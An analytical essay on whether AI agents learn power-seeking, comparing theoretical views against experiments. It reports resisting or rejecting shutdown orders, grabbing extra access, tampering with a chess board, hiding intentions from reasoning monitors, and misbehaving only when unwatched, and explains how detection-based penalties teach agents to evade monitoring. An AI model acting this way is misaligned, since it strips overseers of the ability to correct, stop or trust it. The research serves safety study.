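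If training in reasoning makes agents better at finding means to their ends, power-seeking reasoning might become more common as that training continues. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This method uses tasks, such as mathematics and code, whose answers a program can check. They gave 16 saved versions of the model the same 76 prompts about behaviors such as evading shutdown and copying itself, and another model judged the answers.

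Power-seeking or similar reasoning appeared in 25 per cent of answers before preference training and RLVR, 38 per cent after preference training, 46 per cent early in RLVR, and 12 per cent in the final version. Between the first and last versions, 13 prompts stopped producing such answers and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

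This is evidence against a steady rise, but a defender of the combined view could reply that learning to solve mathematics problems gives an agent narrow goals for which power is little use. The measurements are also uncertain. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of answers at the peak, compared with 88 per cent for the final version. Alparslan and colleagues also capped each response at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which could have cut off some of the later versions' conclusions if those versions reasoned for longer before answering.

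## Predictions about environment design

Alparslan and colleagues compared stages of a single training run, so their results can't show what would have happened if the tasks had rewarded something else. Developers choose what the training tasks reward, and they can often influence what an agent stands to gain after deployment. The three views differ on whether changing the training rewards or changing those later incentives does more to prevent power-seeking.

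### Changing the payoffs or the options

Suppose the migration agent's developers keep its practice tasks, including the passwords in configuration files, but stop logins from raising the score. The restricted account can now reach every table the job requires, the timer always leaves enough time, and graders give no credit for extra speed or files. Alternatively, the developers could leave training as it was and have the company limit the password so that it unlocks only one more folder and gives no control over the midnight timer.

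A forecaster who holds the reinforcement-history view expects the change in training to matter most. By the earlier formula for login rates, an agent that gains nothing from logging in stays at its starting rate, which was 1 per cent in that example. Reducing what the password opens doesn't change anything the agent has learned. If the configuration file looks the same as in practice, the agent will try the password about as often as before. (Developers would have to count attempts, since no agent can use access that the server refuses.)

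This forecast assumes that logging in was never rewarded. If the developers remove the reward only after the agent has learned to log in, the scores will, on average, neither raise nor lower its login rate. The penalty for departing from the starting network would bring the rate back down, unless the developers now measure departures from a network that has already learned to log in.

Someone forecasting from the theorems would expect the opposite, because the count of reward functions depends on the number of options and not on past payoffs. In the simple case with no discounting, reducing the number of end states other than shutdown from nine to one lowers the probability of avoiding shutdown from 90 to 50 per cent. *The Veto Variable* describes POWERplay, a set of tools from Gladstone AI that measures such incentives in small simulated environments. Developers could in principle use it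 to compare layouts before deploying an agent.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem gives the same two figures, but only as minimums, and the true probability may barely change. With the rewards and discount factor of the earlier example, in which the agent collected the shutdown reward only once, cutting the number of recurrent states from nine to one lowers the probability of avoiding shutdown from almost 100 per cent to 95 per cent. The developers would have to remove the last recurrent state as well to lower the probability much.

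On the combined view, removing the payoff helps as long as the agent can do its job without the login. If the company's restricted account can't read a table the job needs, the agent is in the same position as the report-writing agent without its sales figures, and it may log in anyway. Reducing the password's privileges then helps only if it removes access to that table. If the company removed forty other privileges instead, the agent would still have a reason to log in.

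| Change | Theorem-based view | Reinforcement-history view | Combined view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins never raise the score in training | Little effect | Far fewer logins | Far fewer logins, unless the new job needs one |
| The password opens much less on the company's server | Fewer logins | Little effect if the situation looks the same | Fewer logins only if they no longer help with the job |

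### Experiments that change what training rewards

MACHIAVELLI (Pan et al., 2023) is a collection of 134 text games in which players choose among listed actions. Labels record how many points each action earns and whether it involves harm, deception or a gain in power. The power score combines physical energy, money, social influence and influence over other characters' well-being.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues trained new agents on ten of these games, with a separate agent for each game. One set learned only from the game's own reward. A second set also had an "artificial conscience" from the 2023 work, a text classifier that lowered the estimated value of actions it labeled immoral, damaging to others or power-seeking. The table shows average results, with points as a percentage of those available and power scaled so that an agent choosing actions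 at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained on game reward | 29.7 | 163.7 |
| Trained with the penalty as well | 27.7 | 106.3 |

The penalty removed about 90 per cent of the power that agents had gained through training, but only 11 per cent of the points they had gained. Most of the extra power therefore brought little reward. Training on game reward alone still produced that power, which fits the earlier calculation that a small average advantage is enough to establish a behavior if nothing opposes it.

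This experiment compares agents that had the same options in each game but different training histories, so it is evidence that rewards matter. However, the penalty punished power instead of just leaving it unrewarded. It also covered killing, stealing and other harms that tend to go with power in these games, so power may have fallen partly as a side effect. Mujtaba and colleagues tested each agent on the game it had trained on, where a defender of the theorems would also expect training to determine behavior.

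The researchers also trained agents without the penalty and steered them afterwards. When a classifier had as much influence on each choice as the trained agent did, power fell to about 96, but points fell to 15.6. The steered agents kept only a fifth of the points that training had added, compared with almost nine tenths for the agents trained with the penalty. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods used different classifiers and reached different levels of power. But only agents that face the penalty during training can learn other ways to earn points.

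A smaller experiment comes closer to changing only whether a resource is useful. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a grid world where they gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point for each collision with a monster. Agents could also pick up shields, which never earned points. If a monster hit an agent carrying a shield, the collision destroyed both the monster and the shield.

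Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were almost always useful. Others trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, long enough for them to destroy the monsters and find that shields no longer helped. When all the agents were then run for 200 steps, those trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and gathered fewer apples as a result. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on longer episodes picked up shields at about the same rate as a random agent.

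Since every agent had the same options in the test, the difference must come from training. The result fits the reinforcement-history view well, if that view covers resources that only helped agents avoid losses. It is harder to explain with a simple version of the combined view, because an agent planning to maximise apples would have stopped collecting shields. The agents trained on short episodes may have come to value shields for their own sake, or they may not have been planning at all. The longer episodes also gave agents experience of a world without monsters, so Shah and colleagues changed both how often shields were useful and which situations the agents saw.

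*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that agents in its experiment with surplus keys may have learned to collect keys because keys were a more frequent target than opened boxes. Wider permissions could also become a goal if an agent acquires them many times while completing each task.

Training can fail to correct a misgeneralized goal when counterexamples are rare. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that just goes there does well. They prove that if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough, training that gets close to the best average return can still produce a mouse that always goes to the corner.

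If returns range from 0 to 1, an agent with the wrong goal can lose at most 1 in each task where that goal lowers its return. Suppose logging in lowers the migration agent's return in 2 per cent of practice tasks and makes no difference in the rest. An agent that always logs in then loses at most 0.02 on average. If the developers stop training once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible, this agent could pass. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

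Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose continually choosing training tasks on which the agent's return falls furthest short of the best achievable. A mouse that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner would then keep being trained on mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than standard training, but they sometimes failed too.

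Training on tasks in which a login makes no difference can't remove a tendency the agent already had. Arghal and colleagues suggest that their agent may have picked up useless keys because it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. To remove such a tendency, developers would need tasks in which acting on it lowers the score.

### Penalties that depend on being noticed

The simplest way to discourage logins is to take points off for them, but graders can penalise only the logins they notice. Suppose a login gains the migration agent half a point in every practice task, and graders subtract 2 points when they see it, which happens in 40 per cent of tasks. If the agent can't tell which tasks these are, a login lowers its score by 0.3 points on average. With the same starting rate and penalty for departing from the starting network as in the earlier example, the login rate falls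 from one in 100 to about one in 40,000.

Now suppose a logging program is visible in every task that the graders check. The agent can learn one response for tasks with the program and another for tasks without it. The same formula gives these login rates:

| Training | Logging program visible | No logging program |
|---|---|---|
| Logins pay, no penalty | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Logins pay, penalty if noticed | Almost 0% | 99.6% |
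| Logins don't pay, no penalty | 1% | 1% |
| Logins don't pay, penalty if noticed | Almost 0% | 1% |

Doubling the penalty would not change the right-hand column, because no login in those tasks incurs it. The developers could hide the logging program or check tasks at random so that the agent can't tell which tasks are monitored. They could also stop logins from increasing the reward, which works even in unmonitored tasks. If they test only with the logging program running, the agent in the second row will look as safe as the one in the fourth.

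Ngo and colleagues argue that penalties can teach a policy which unwanted behaviors go unnoticed. Supervisors would then find it hard to tell whether the policy had improved or was only misbehaving more subtly. This is an argument about future systems, not an experimental result, but they cite some precursors. In one, a claw trained to grab a ball learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be gripping the ball. In another, digital organisms evolved to stop unwanted behavior during evaluation and resume it afterwards.

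A possible example comes from research on language models described in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). Developers monitored models' written reasoning to prevent cheating, and the models seem to have learned to leave their intentions out of it. A developer who saw only the cleaner reasoning might have concluded that the models no longer intended to cheat.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a model by Elliott Thornley that helps explain what a general restraint would require. In the model, an agent can press its own shutdown button, leave the button alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome of staying on will try to prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

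Penalizing every attempt might teach the agent to dislike tampering itself, in which case Thornley's result would no longer apply. Penalizing only the attempts that are noticed could teach it to dislike getting caught, a consequence it can plan around. If the agent never tampered unnoticed in training, both lessons would fit its training record equally well. On the combined view, an agent that learned to avoid getting caught might also try to evade kinds of monitoring it had never encountered. An agent guided only by habit would not have this reason to evade them.

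The artificial conscience in MACHIAVELLI avoided part of this problem because it checked every action, but it could still misclassify some. The overall fall in power doesn't show whether the agents learned general restraint or learned which actions the classifier flagged.

Removing the reward for power-seeking avoids the problem of detecting it but may reduce performance. Thorstad examines a proposal to train agents so that longer episodes earn no extra reward, which removes a reason to avoid interruption. He argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that developers need better evidence of shutdown resistance before they can judge whether the loss of performance is justified.

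### Shutdown tests on finished models

Much of that evidence comes from Palisade Research, which reported in 2025 that some language models sabotage attempts to shut them down. Thorstad summarises a later paper on these experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who tested thirteen models. Each model solved a list of mathematics problems and ran a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that its next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

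OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling the models to comply even if this interrupted their task left Grok 4's rate at 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction took priority over all others.

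Palisade suggested that training on mathematics and code may have rewarded models for getting round obstacles. This reinforcement-history explanation fits the setting, because the shutdown script would stop the model from finishing the remaining problems. Models with the same options and the same instruction resisted shutdown in anything from 0 to 72 per cent of runs, and a count of options can't explain that variation. But Palisade tested only finished models, whose training differed in many ways. To test Palisade's explanation, someone would have to train otherwise similar models with and without a reward for getting round obstacles.

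Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explain the result. The models were told to solve the problems and to accept shutdown, and it wasn't clear which took priority. The researchers ran their own version of the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply. Without an advance instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs, and with one it complied in 84 per cent. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority and explained how to carry it out, Gemini complied every time.

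The clearer instructions had the same effect on o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied when the researchers told them that a newer model would replace them. Again, they always complied when the shutdown request came after they had submitted their answers.

This last result is good evidence that a general drive to survive did not cause the resistance in this test. It is much less useful for choosing between the reinforcement-history view and the combined view. A model might have learned to get round obstacles to a task, or it might have worked out that it needed to keep running to finish. In either case, we would expect the resistance to stop once the task was over.

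The effect of clear instructions is also consistent with both explanations, since both predict resistance when instructions conflict and compliance when they don't. A model may see that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task and still obey a clear order to stop. A proponent of the reinforcement-history view can explain that obedience as behavior that training rewarded.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers should state in advance the ordinary explanations for such behavior. They draw a parallel with 1970s research on whether apes could learn sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace asked whether his chimpanzee Nim was forming sentences or had learned that frantic signing brought treats sooner. In a shutdown test, the ordinary explanation to rule out is that the model is trying to follow its instructions and has misjudged which one matters more.

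Thorstad adds that the experiments involved a single kind of task and no serious harm. He thinks they provide some evidence that leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but little evidence that the models would do so in a catastrophe.

### Finished models with room to gain power

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven finished models in a setting much closer to the migration agent's. Each model did ten administration tasks in a row on a simulated Linux machine. The researchers designed the tasks so that extra power would help but was never necessary. For example, a model asked to set up remote access could also add its own key to keep a way back in. A language model judged the results.

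The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed in 40 cases. Corrected rates ranged from 0 to about 5.6 per cent across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it started on later tasks before anyone asked it to. A stricter count would probably be higher, because the researchers told the judge not to flag unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice.

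These rates are low for models that could often have gained something from extra power. A defender of the theorem-based view could reply that the gains were too small to justify the effort or risk. Azarm and colleagues did not test that reply, because they did not vary how much access the models could gain. They also did not compare models with different training histories.

To vary what the models stood to lose, the researchers added a warning to some prompts that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests. With this threat alone, the judge flagged 1 per cent of tasks (7 of 700), compared with 2 per cent (14 of 700) in the baseline. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. When the researchers combined the threat with a warning that they would look for shortcuts, the rate was 2.1 per cent, the same as with that warning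 alone.

The threat did change how one model worked. Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier, and explained in one case that it was at 69 per cent and wanted to get above 70. It had connected its survival to its test results without needing extra access. The prompt had stated this connection, so the model didn't have to discover it.

The low rates also exclude refusals to stop. Azarm and colleagues sent the models a security alert that told them to abandon their task and included a code from the original prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts, usually because it took them for attempts to trick it. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs and asked for better proof of authority. As in the mathematics test, a model may keep working because it doubts the order rather than to preserve itself.

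Power-seeking was more common when tasks took more turns. The judge flagged 1 per cent of tasks that took five turns or fewer and 8.7 per cent of those that took 16 to 20, and the link remained after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. Summerfield and colleagues describe something similar in chess, where language-model agents sometimes altered the board to beat a strong program, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play.

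On the combined view, these agents seek extra access or cheat because the ordinary route has failed and they are looking for another. But training on difficult tasks could also have taught them to respond this way, by rewarding persistence and workarounds after a failure. Longer attempts also give a model more chances to do something the judge will flag. In Gemini's case, Azarm and colleagues think hallucination may explain the link.

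## Predictions about scale

Researchers often expect power-seeking to become more common as developers scale up AI systems, but scaling up can mean at least four different things. The migration agent could become capable of solving harder problems. Its developers could train it for longer on the same tasks, or add new kinds of task, such as auditing accounts. The company could also deploy it where there is more to gain, for example on a machine whose password opens the whole network. A new model usually differs from an older one in several of these ways, so if it seeks power more often, there are many possible explanations.

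| What grows | Theorem-based view | Reinforcement-history view | Combined view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | More power-seeking | More only if the agent finds more payoffs from power in training | More on tasks where power helps |
| Length of training | More until the agent is close to optimal | More or less, depending on whether power raised the score | More while planning improves |
| Number of environments | Little change | Depends on how many of them reward power | More, even if none of them reward power |
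| Options after deployment | More | Little change if the situation looks the same | More only if the new options help |

The optimal-policy theorems assume an agent that can find the best policy, so they should describe capable agents better than weak ones. On the reinforcement-history view, capability matters mainly during training, because a more capable agent is more likely to work out what a password opens and collect the reward for using it. If using passwords never raises the score, the extra capability gives the agent no reason to log in.

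On the combined view, capability also affects power-seeking after training, because a better planner will notice uses for power that a weaker one misses. But a more capable agent may need power less often. If it can reconstruct the missing sales figures from the documents in its folder, it has no reason to take the finance role. The combined view therefore predicts more power-seeking on tasks that are still hard for the agent, and perhaps less on tasks that have become easy.

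The theorem-based prediction levels off quickly as the agent's options increase. In the simple case with no discounting, going from 99 to 999 end states other than shutdown raises the probability of avoiding shutdown only from 99 to 99.9 per cent. Tarsney also proved that some positions can't be ranked by power, so a larger network that closes off some of the agent's old options may not support any prediction.

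### Longer training

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a small mathematical model to show how the effect of training can reverse partway through. An agent can fail at a task, complete it honestly or use a hack. Honest attempts work 80 per cent of the time and the hack always works, so their average rewards are 0.8 and 1.

Suppose the migration agent's ordinary account and the administrator's password have the same two success rates, 80 and 100 per cent respectively. At first, the agent uses the ordinary account 9 per cent of the time, logs in as administrator 1 per cent of the time and otherwise fails, for an average reward of 0.082. Training gives each action a push equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The push is 0.065 for the ordinary account (0.09 × 0.718) and 0.009 for the administrator login (0.01 × 0.918).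 The ordinary account gets about seven times the push, even though it earns less, because the agent tries it more often.

Later in training, the agent no longer fails and uses the ordinary account 99 per cent of the time. The average reward is now 0.802, slightly more than the ordinary account earns, so each further step makes logins a little more likely. If developers stopped training here, the agent would almost never log in, but with enough further training it would almost always do so.

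The earlier prediction was that an agent stays at its starting login rate if logins don't affect its score. In this model, that holds when the agent has only two choices. If the agent can also fail, training reinforces the more common of two equally successful actions more strongly, so the gap between them grows. Long training on such tasks would therefore make logins rarer relative to the ordinary route. Geodesic presents these as toy models, not as evidence about language models.

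*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of training length on real but very small networks. The networks played a text game in which a key usually opens a chest. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a hammer. The researchers wrote all 9 million games that each network learned from, so they could control how often those games showed a player switching to the hammer after two failures with the key.

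They then used a form of reinforcement learning in which the network attempts each problem several times and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group's average. A group can push the network toward the hammer only if at least one attempt uses it and wins. The share of runs that learned to switch rose with the expected number of such groups, from one in ten at about 10 groups to half at about 35 and nine in ten at about 80.

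Runs tended to learn to switch either for all nine locks and similar obstacles in the test or for none. Out of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. When the training games had shown the switch least often, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning made the switch rarer still. But when the researchers gave one of these rare cases four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

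Suppose the migration agent logs in once in 10,000 attempts, half of those logins raise its score, and it attempts each practice task 16 times. About one task in 1,250 would then include a rewarded login, so the agent would need about 44,000 tasks to reach the threshold of 35 such tasks. Developers who stopped at 10,000 tasks would expect eight tasks with a rewarded login, would probably see logins becoming rarer, and might conclude that further training was safe. The threshold comes from networks with at most 85 million weights and changed with the training method, so it could be very different for a large model.

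The game also complicates the reinforcement-history view, because what the networks learned carried over to cases where the action had never been rewarded. In one run, the network never tried the hammer on one obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. A developer who recorded only the payoffs from passwords could therefore miss the effect of rewards for other workarounds. The training games may have encouraged this carry-over, because they came from two kinds of player, one that switched early on every obstacle and one that switched very late. A network could therefore have learned to imitate the first player everywhere.

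*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested a language model for reward-seeking over the course of reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents describing its grader's preferences, then checked whether its behavior changed to match. Later versions generally reasoned more about the contents of these documents, though not at every step. This reasoning was almost always about the grader. The result suggests that longer training can strengthen a general way of thinking about tasks, but thinking about a grader is not the same as seeking power.

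### More kinds of task

*Physics of RL* models mathematically when an agent starts to reason about how its work is graded, instead of just learning what works on each task. It builds on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which starts from the idea that reinforcement learning favors motivations that produce high-scoring behavior.

In the model, an agent's expected reward in one environment is

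expected reward = p × g + (1 − p) × l.

Here p is the share of attempts in which the agent reasons about the grader, g is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it doesn't. The post calls l the local skill because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may not work elsewhere. Training raises p when g is above l and lowers it when g is below l. Both g and l also rise with practice, and each rises faster when more attempts use that approach.

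In a single environment, reasoning about the grader can prevail over skill specific to that environment in two ways. It can start out ahead and spread before that skill catches up, or start level and improve much faster. Otherwise, the agent learns to score well without thinking about the grader.

Adding environments favors the general pattern over local skills if the general pattern transfers better between them. Knowing how to copy a database is little help with auditing accounts, but the question "how will this be graded?" applies to both. Each new environment then gives the general pattern more practice but doesn't make the local skills improve any faster. The critical diversity is the number of environments above which the general pattern outweighs the local skills.

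As a simplified example, suppose that the general pattern, reasoning about the grader, starts 0.4 points ahead of the local skill in every environment, and that the local skill closes this gap steadily over 100 training steps. Growth in the general pattern carries over fully to the other environments, local skills don't carry over at all, and the learning rate is 0.5, as in the earlier login example. If the agent initially uses the general pattern in 1 per cent of attempts, training in a single environment would raise that share to only about 1.1 per cent before the gap closed. Training in about 11 environments would raise it to 50 per cent. From a starting share of 0.1 per cent, reaching 50 per cent would take about 100 environments. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar relationship, with the starting frequency and the number of environments needed forming a nearly straight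 line on logarithmic scales.

The model relies on several assumptions that nobody has tested:

- Every attempt either uses the general pattern or doesn't, and one number describes how inclined the agent is to use it.
- Getting better at a task without the general pattern doesn't make the agent any better at it with the pattern, or the other way round.
- The agent could eventually get a perfect score by either route.
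- The effects of different environments on one another simply add up.
- The agent trains on all the environments at once, instead of moving from easy ones to hard ones.

The simulations in which environments differ also assume that reasoning about the grader helps on average and carries over at least as well as local skills. Their results depend mostly on these two assumptions. A commenter on the post objects that the model leaves out the effort of reasoning, and that thinking about the grader may not be worth that effort if an agent needs the local skill anyway. Another commenter suggests that motives tied to a particular task might make the best strategies easier to find and learn.

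In a footnote, *Physics of RL* says that much of its discussion could apply equally well to other patterns that help on enough of the training tasks, such as instrumental power-seeking. The extension is reasonable, but seeking power helps on fewer tasks than seeking reward. An agent that can work out how it is graded can use that knowledge on almost any task, because the grade is what training rewards. Extra access, for example, doesn't help with a mathematics problem that the agent can solve on its own.

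On the reinforcement-history view, adding environments could make power-seeking either more or less common. Suppose that looking for extra access gains 0.4 points in environments where it helps and loses 0.05 points in wasted steps everywhere else. If it helps in 20 per cent of environments, the average gain is 0.04, and adding more environments in the same proportions strengthens the behaviour. If it helps in only 10 per cent, the average is a loss of 0.005, and adding more weakens it.

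The combined view predicts an increase in both cases. Planning helps on most kinds of task, so varied training should favor it over local habits. An agent that plans well can then discover uses for power later. The number of environments matters least in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. More varied training leaves fewer states that the agent has never visited, but in those states the lower bound of n/(n + 1) doesn't depend on how many environments the agent trained in.

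### What happened during one training run

Alparslan and colleagues (October 2026) produced the most detailed record of how power-seeking answers change during training. They used InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues created in 2025 to test whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Because they followed a single model, differences between models can't explain their results.

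The 76 prompts cover six model behaviors: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deceiving people. In one prompt, the model is organizing a climate conference that influential skeptics plan to attend, and is asked whether it would consider subtle ways of managing them. In another, it reports on a delayed project to a boss who may replace it if he expects the project to fail. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as power-seeking or a related behavior.

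The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and preference training teaches it to favor the better of two answers.

| Stage of training | Answers counted | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
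| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise early in RLVR, followed by a fall. The rise is less clear than the fall. Most of it came during preference training, before RLVR, and the peak at step 200 is isolated, with 34 per cent at step 175 and 38 per cent at step 275. The ten versions from step 50 to step 600 average about 37 per cent, almost the same as before RLVR. The results therefore also fit a long plateau followed by a steep decline.

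The size of the decline depends on the measure. The share of answers over the threshold fell by more than half between the first and last versions, but the average score fell by about a quarter, from 0.30 to 0.22. For the same comparison, the paper's abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 from two tests, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02. Both tests were one-sided, checking for a decrease only, although the usual argument about instrumental convergence would imply an increase. Testing for a change in either direction would double the t-test's p-value and roughly double the other one.

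The second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gives less support than the paper suggests. It agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75 per cent of answers on average, and agreement was highest for the final version. But in every version, the agreement rate is close to 100 per cent minus the share of answers GPT-4o counted. After supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4o counted 25.0 per cent of answers and the judges agreed on 75.0 per cent; at the end, the figures were 11.8 and 88.2 per cent. The average difference between the judges' scores also nearly matches GPT-4o's average score in each version. Both patterns would appear if Gemini scored almost every answer near zero. In that case, the judges agreed more at the end only because GPT-4o counted fewer answers, and Gemini did not independently confirm either the rise or the fall.

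Comparing how many answers each version left unfinished would help to show whether the limit of 1,024 tokens caused part of the fall.

The benchmark also measures what a model writes rather than what it does. Azarm and colleagues watched models act on a simulated machine and found much lower rates than most of those in the table, though the tasks and judges differed too much for a direct comparison. Their judge did flag every run in which they explicitly prompted a model to seek power, so it could at least detect obvious cases.

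If the fall is real, the number of options alone can't explain it, because all 16 versions answered the same prompts. A defender of the theorem-based view could say the benchmark doesn't measure what an agent would choose if its answers had consequences. The fall still counts against the simpler expectation that more optimisation leads to more power-seeking.

The fall fits the reinforcement-history view better. A program that checks a mathematical answer gives no credit for copying oneself or deceiving a boss, and such reasoning would waste space in the answer. Alparslan and colleagues similarly note that these tasks give little direct incentive to acquire resources. The increase during preference training is harder to explain without knowing which answers training favored. If the preferred answers were more ambitious or more willing to play the role in the prompt, the view could account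 for the increase, but someone would have to check the data.

The combined view's explanation is that training on mathematics problems gives an agent narrow goals. This is weaker for InstrumentalEval because the prompts supply the goals. A model that had become better at planning should have found more ways to make the conference succeed, including dishonest ones. It might instead have found better honest ways, or learned not to write down the dishonest ones. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that RLVR may have made such answers less likely without removing whatever in the network produces them.

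### Larger models

Alparslan and colleagues also tested a version of OLMo-3 with 32 billion weights at two stages. The rate fell from 35.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4 per cent at the end of RLVR. The model stopped giving power-seeking answers to seventeen prompts and started giving them to seven others. If there were no real change between the stages, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't test the stages in between, so their results don't show whether the larger model also had a peak.

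The larger model gave power-seeking answers at a higher rate at both stages, which is consistent with the prediction that power-seeking increases with capability. At the end of training, 13 prompts produced such answers only from the larger model and 5 only from the smaller one. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, compared two sizes of another model family, Qwen3, on the same 76 prompts. Each prompt included a short added instruction that either encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the job or told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model labelled as instrumental convergence.

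| Model | Encouraged, 4B | Encouraged, 30B | Discouraged, 4B | Discouraged, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.9% | 60.0% | 23.5% | 25.4% |
| Instruct | 71.8% | 81.7% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Thinking | 81.7% | 73.2% | 9.9% | 4.2% |

The base models had only been pretrained. Developers had trained the Instruct models to follow instructions and the Thinking models to reason at length. When the added instruction encouraged power-seeking, the larger Instruct model had a higher rate than the smaller one, but the larger Thinking model had a lower rate. When the instruction discouraged it, both larger models had lower rates than the smaller ones, by about one answer for Instruct and four for Thinking. Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few percentage points, and these results show no consistent effect of size.

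Training made a much bigger difference than size when the instruction discouraged power-seeking. Among the smaller models, the rate was 23.5 per cent for Base and 4.2 per cent for Instruct on the same prompts. That fits the reinforcement-history view's claim that what training rewards matters more than the options available. However, Base models are worse at following instructions, so part of the difference may reflect how well each model obeyed the added sentence.

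## Predictions about behaviour in new situations

In its practice tasks, the migration agent often found a password in a configuration file, and using it raised the agent's score. Suppose the company now moves the agent to a cloud service where nobody leaves passwords in files. To get wider access there, the agent would have to switch to an administrator's role in a menu, and it has never seen a menu like that.

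As with the report-writing agent, the theorem-based view predicts that this agent will probably take the role whatever its goal is, and the combined view predicts that it will do so if it can work out that the role would help with the job. On the reinforcement-history view, the prediction depends on what the agent learned from its practice tasks. It will ignore the menu if it learned to type in anything labelled as a password, but use it if it learned to take whatever widens its access. Every rewarded login involved both a password and wider access, so the training logs can't show which of the two the agent learned to respond to. Researchers can find out only by testing it in situations where one is present without the other.

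### The maze-solving agent

The best-studied case is an agent from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also the source of the experiment with surplus keys. The agent moves a mouse through a maze and gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. Its training mazes all had different layouts, but the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the idea for such a test to Evan Hubinger, who in 2019 proposed a navigation task in which a location could be a proxy for the intended goal.

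Turner registered a prediction before he saw how the mouse agent behaved when the cheese was elsewhere. He later recalled expecting it to head for the top-right region and look for cheese there, because training had most strongly reinforced cheese-seeking in that region. He also recalled expecting it to go sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues ran the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them. In others it ignored the cheese and went to the corner, and in some it reached neither.

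The researchers could predict with 82 per cent accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the mouse to the cheese on foot, and from the mouse to the cheese in a straight line. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese would have been right 71 per cent of the time. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. This would be odd if the mouse planned its route, because it can't go through walls. But in training, the mouse was always close to the cheese just before it got its reward, so cheese that looks close may have come to attract it more strongly.

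About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of numbers that roughly map the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. Setting a single number in one channel to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, even when the cheese was somewhere else. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, which suggests that the mouse was still drawn to the corner.

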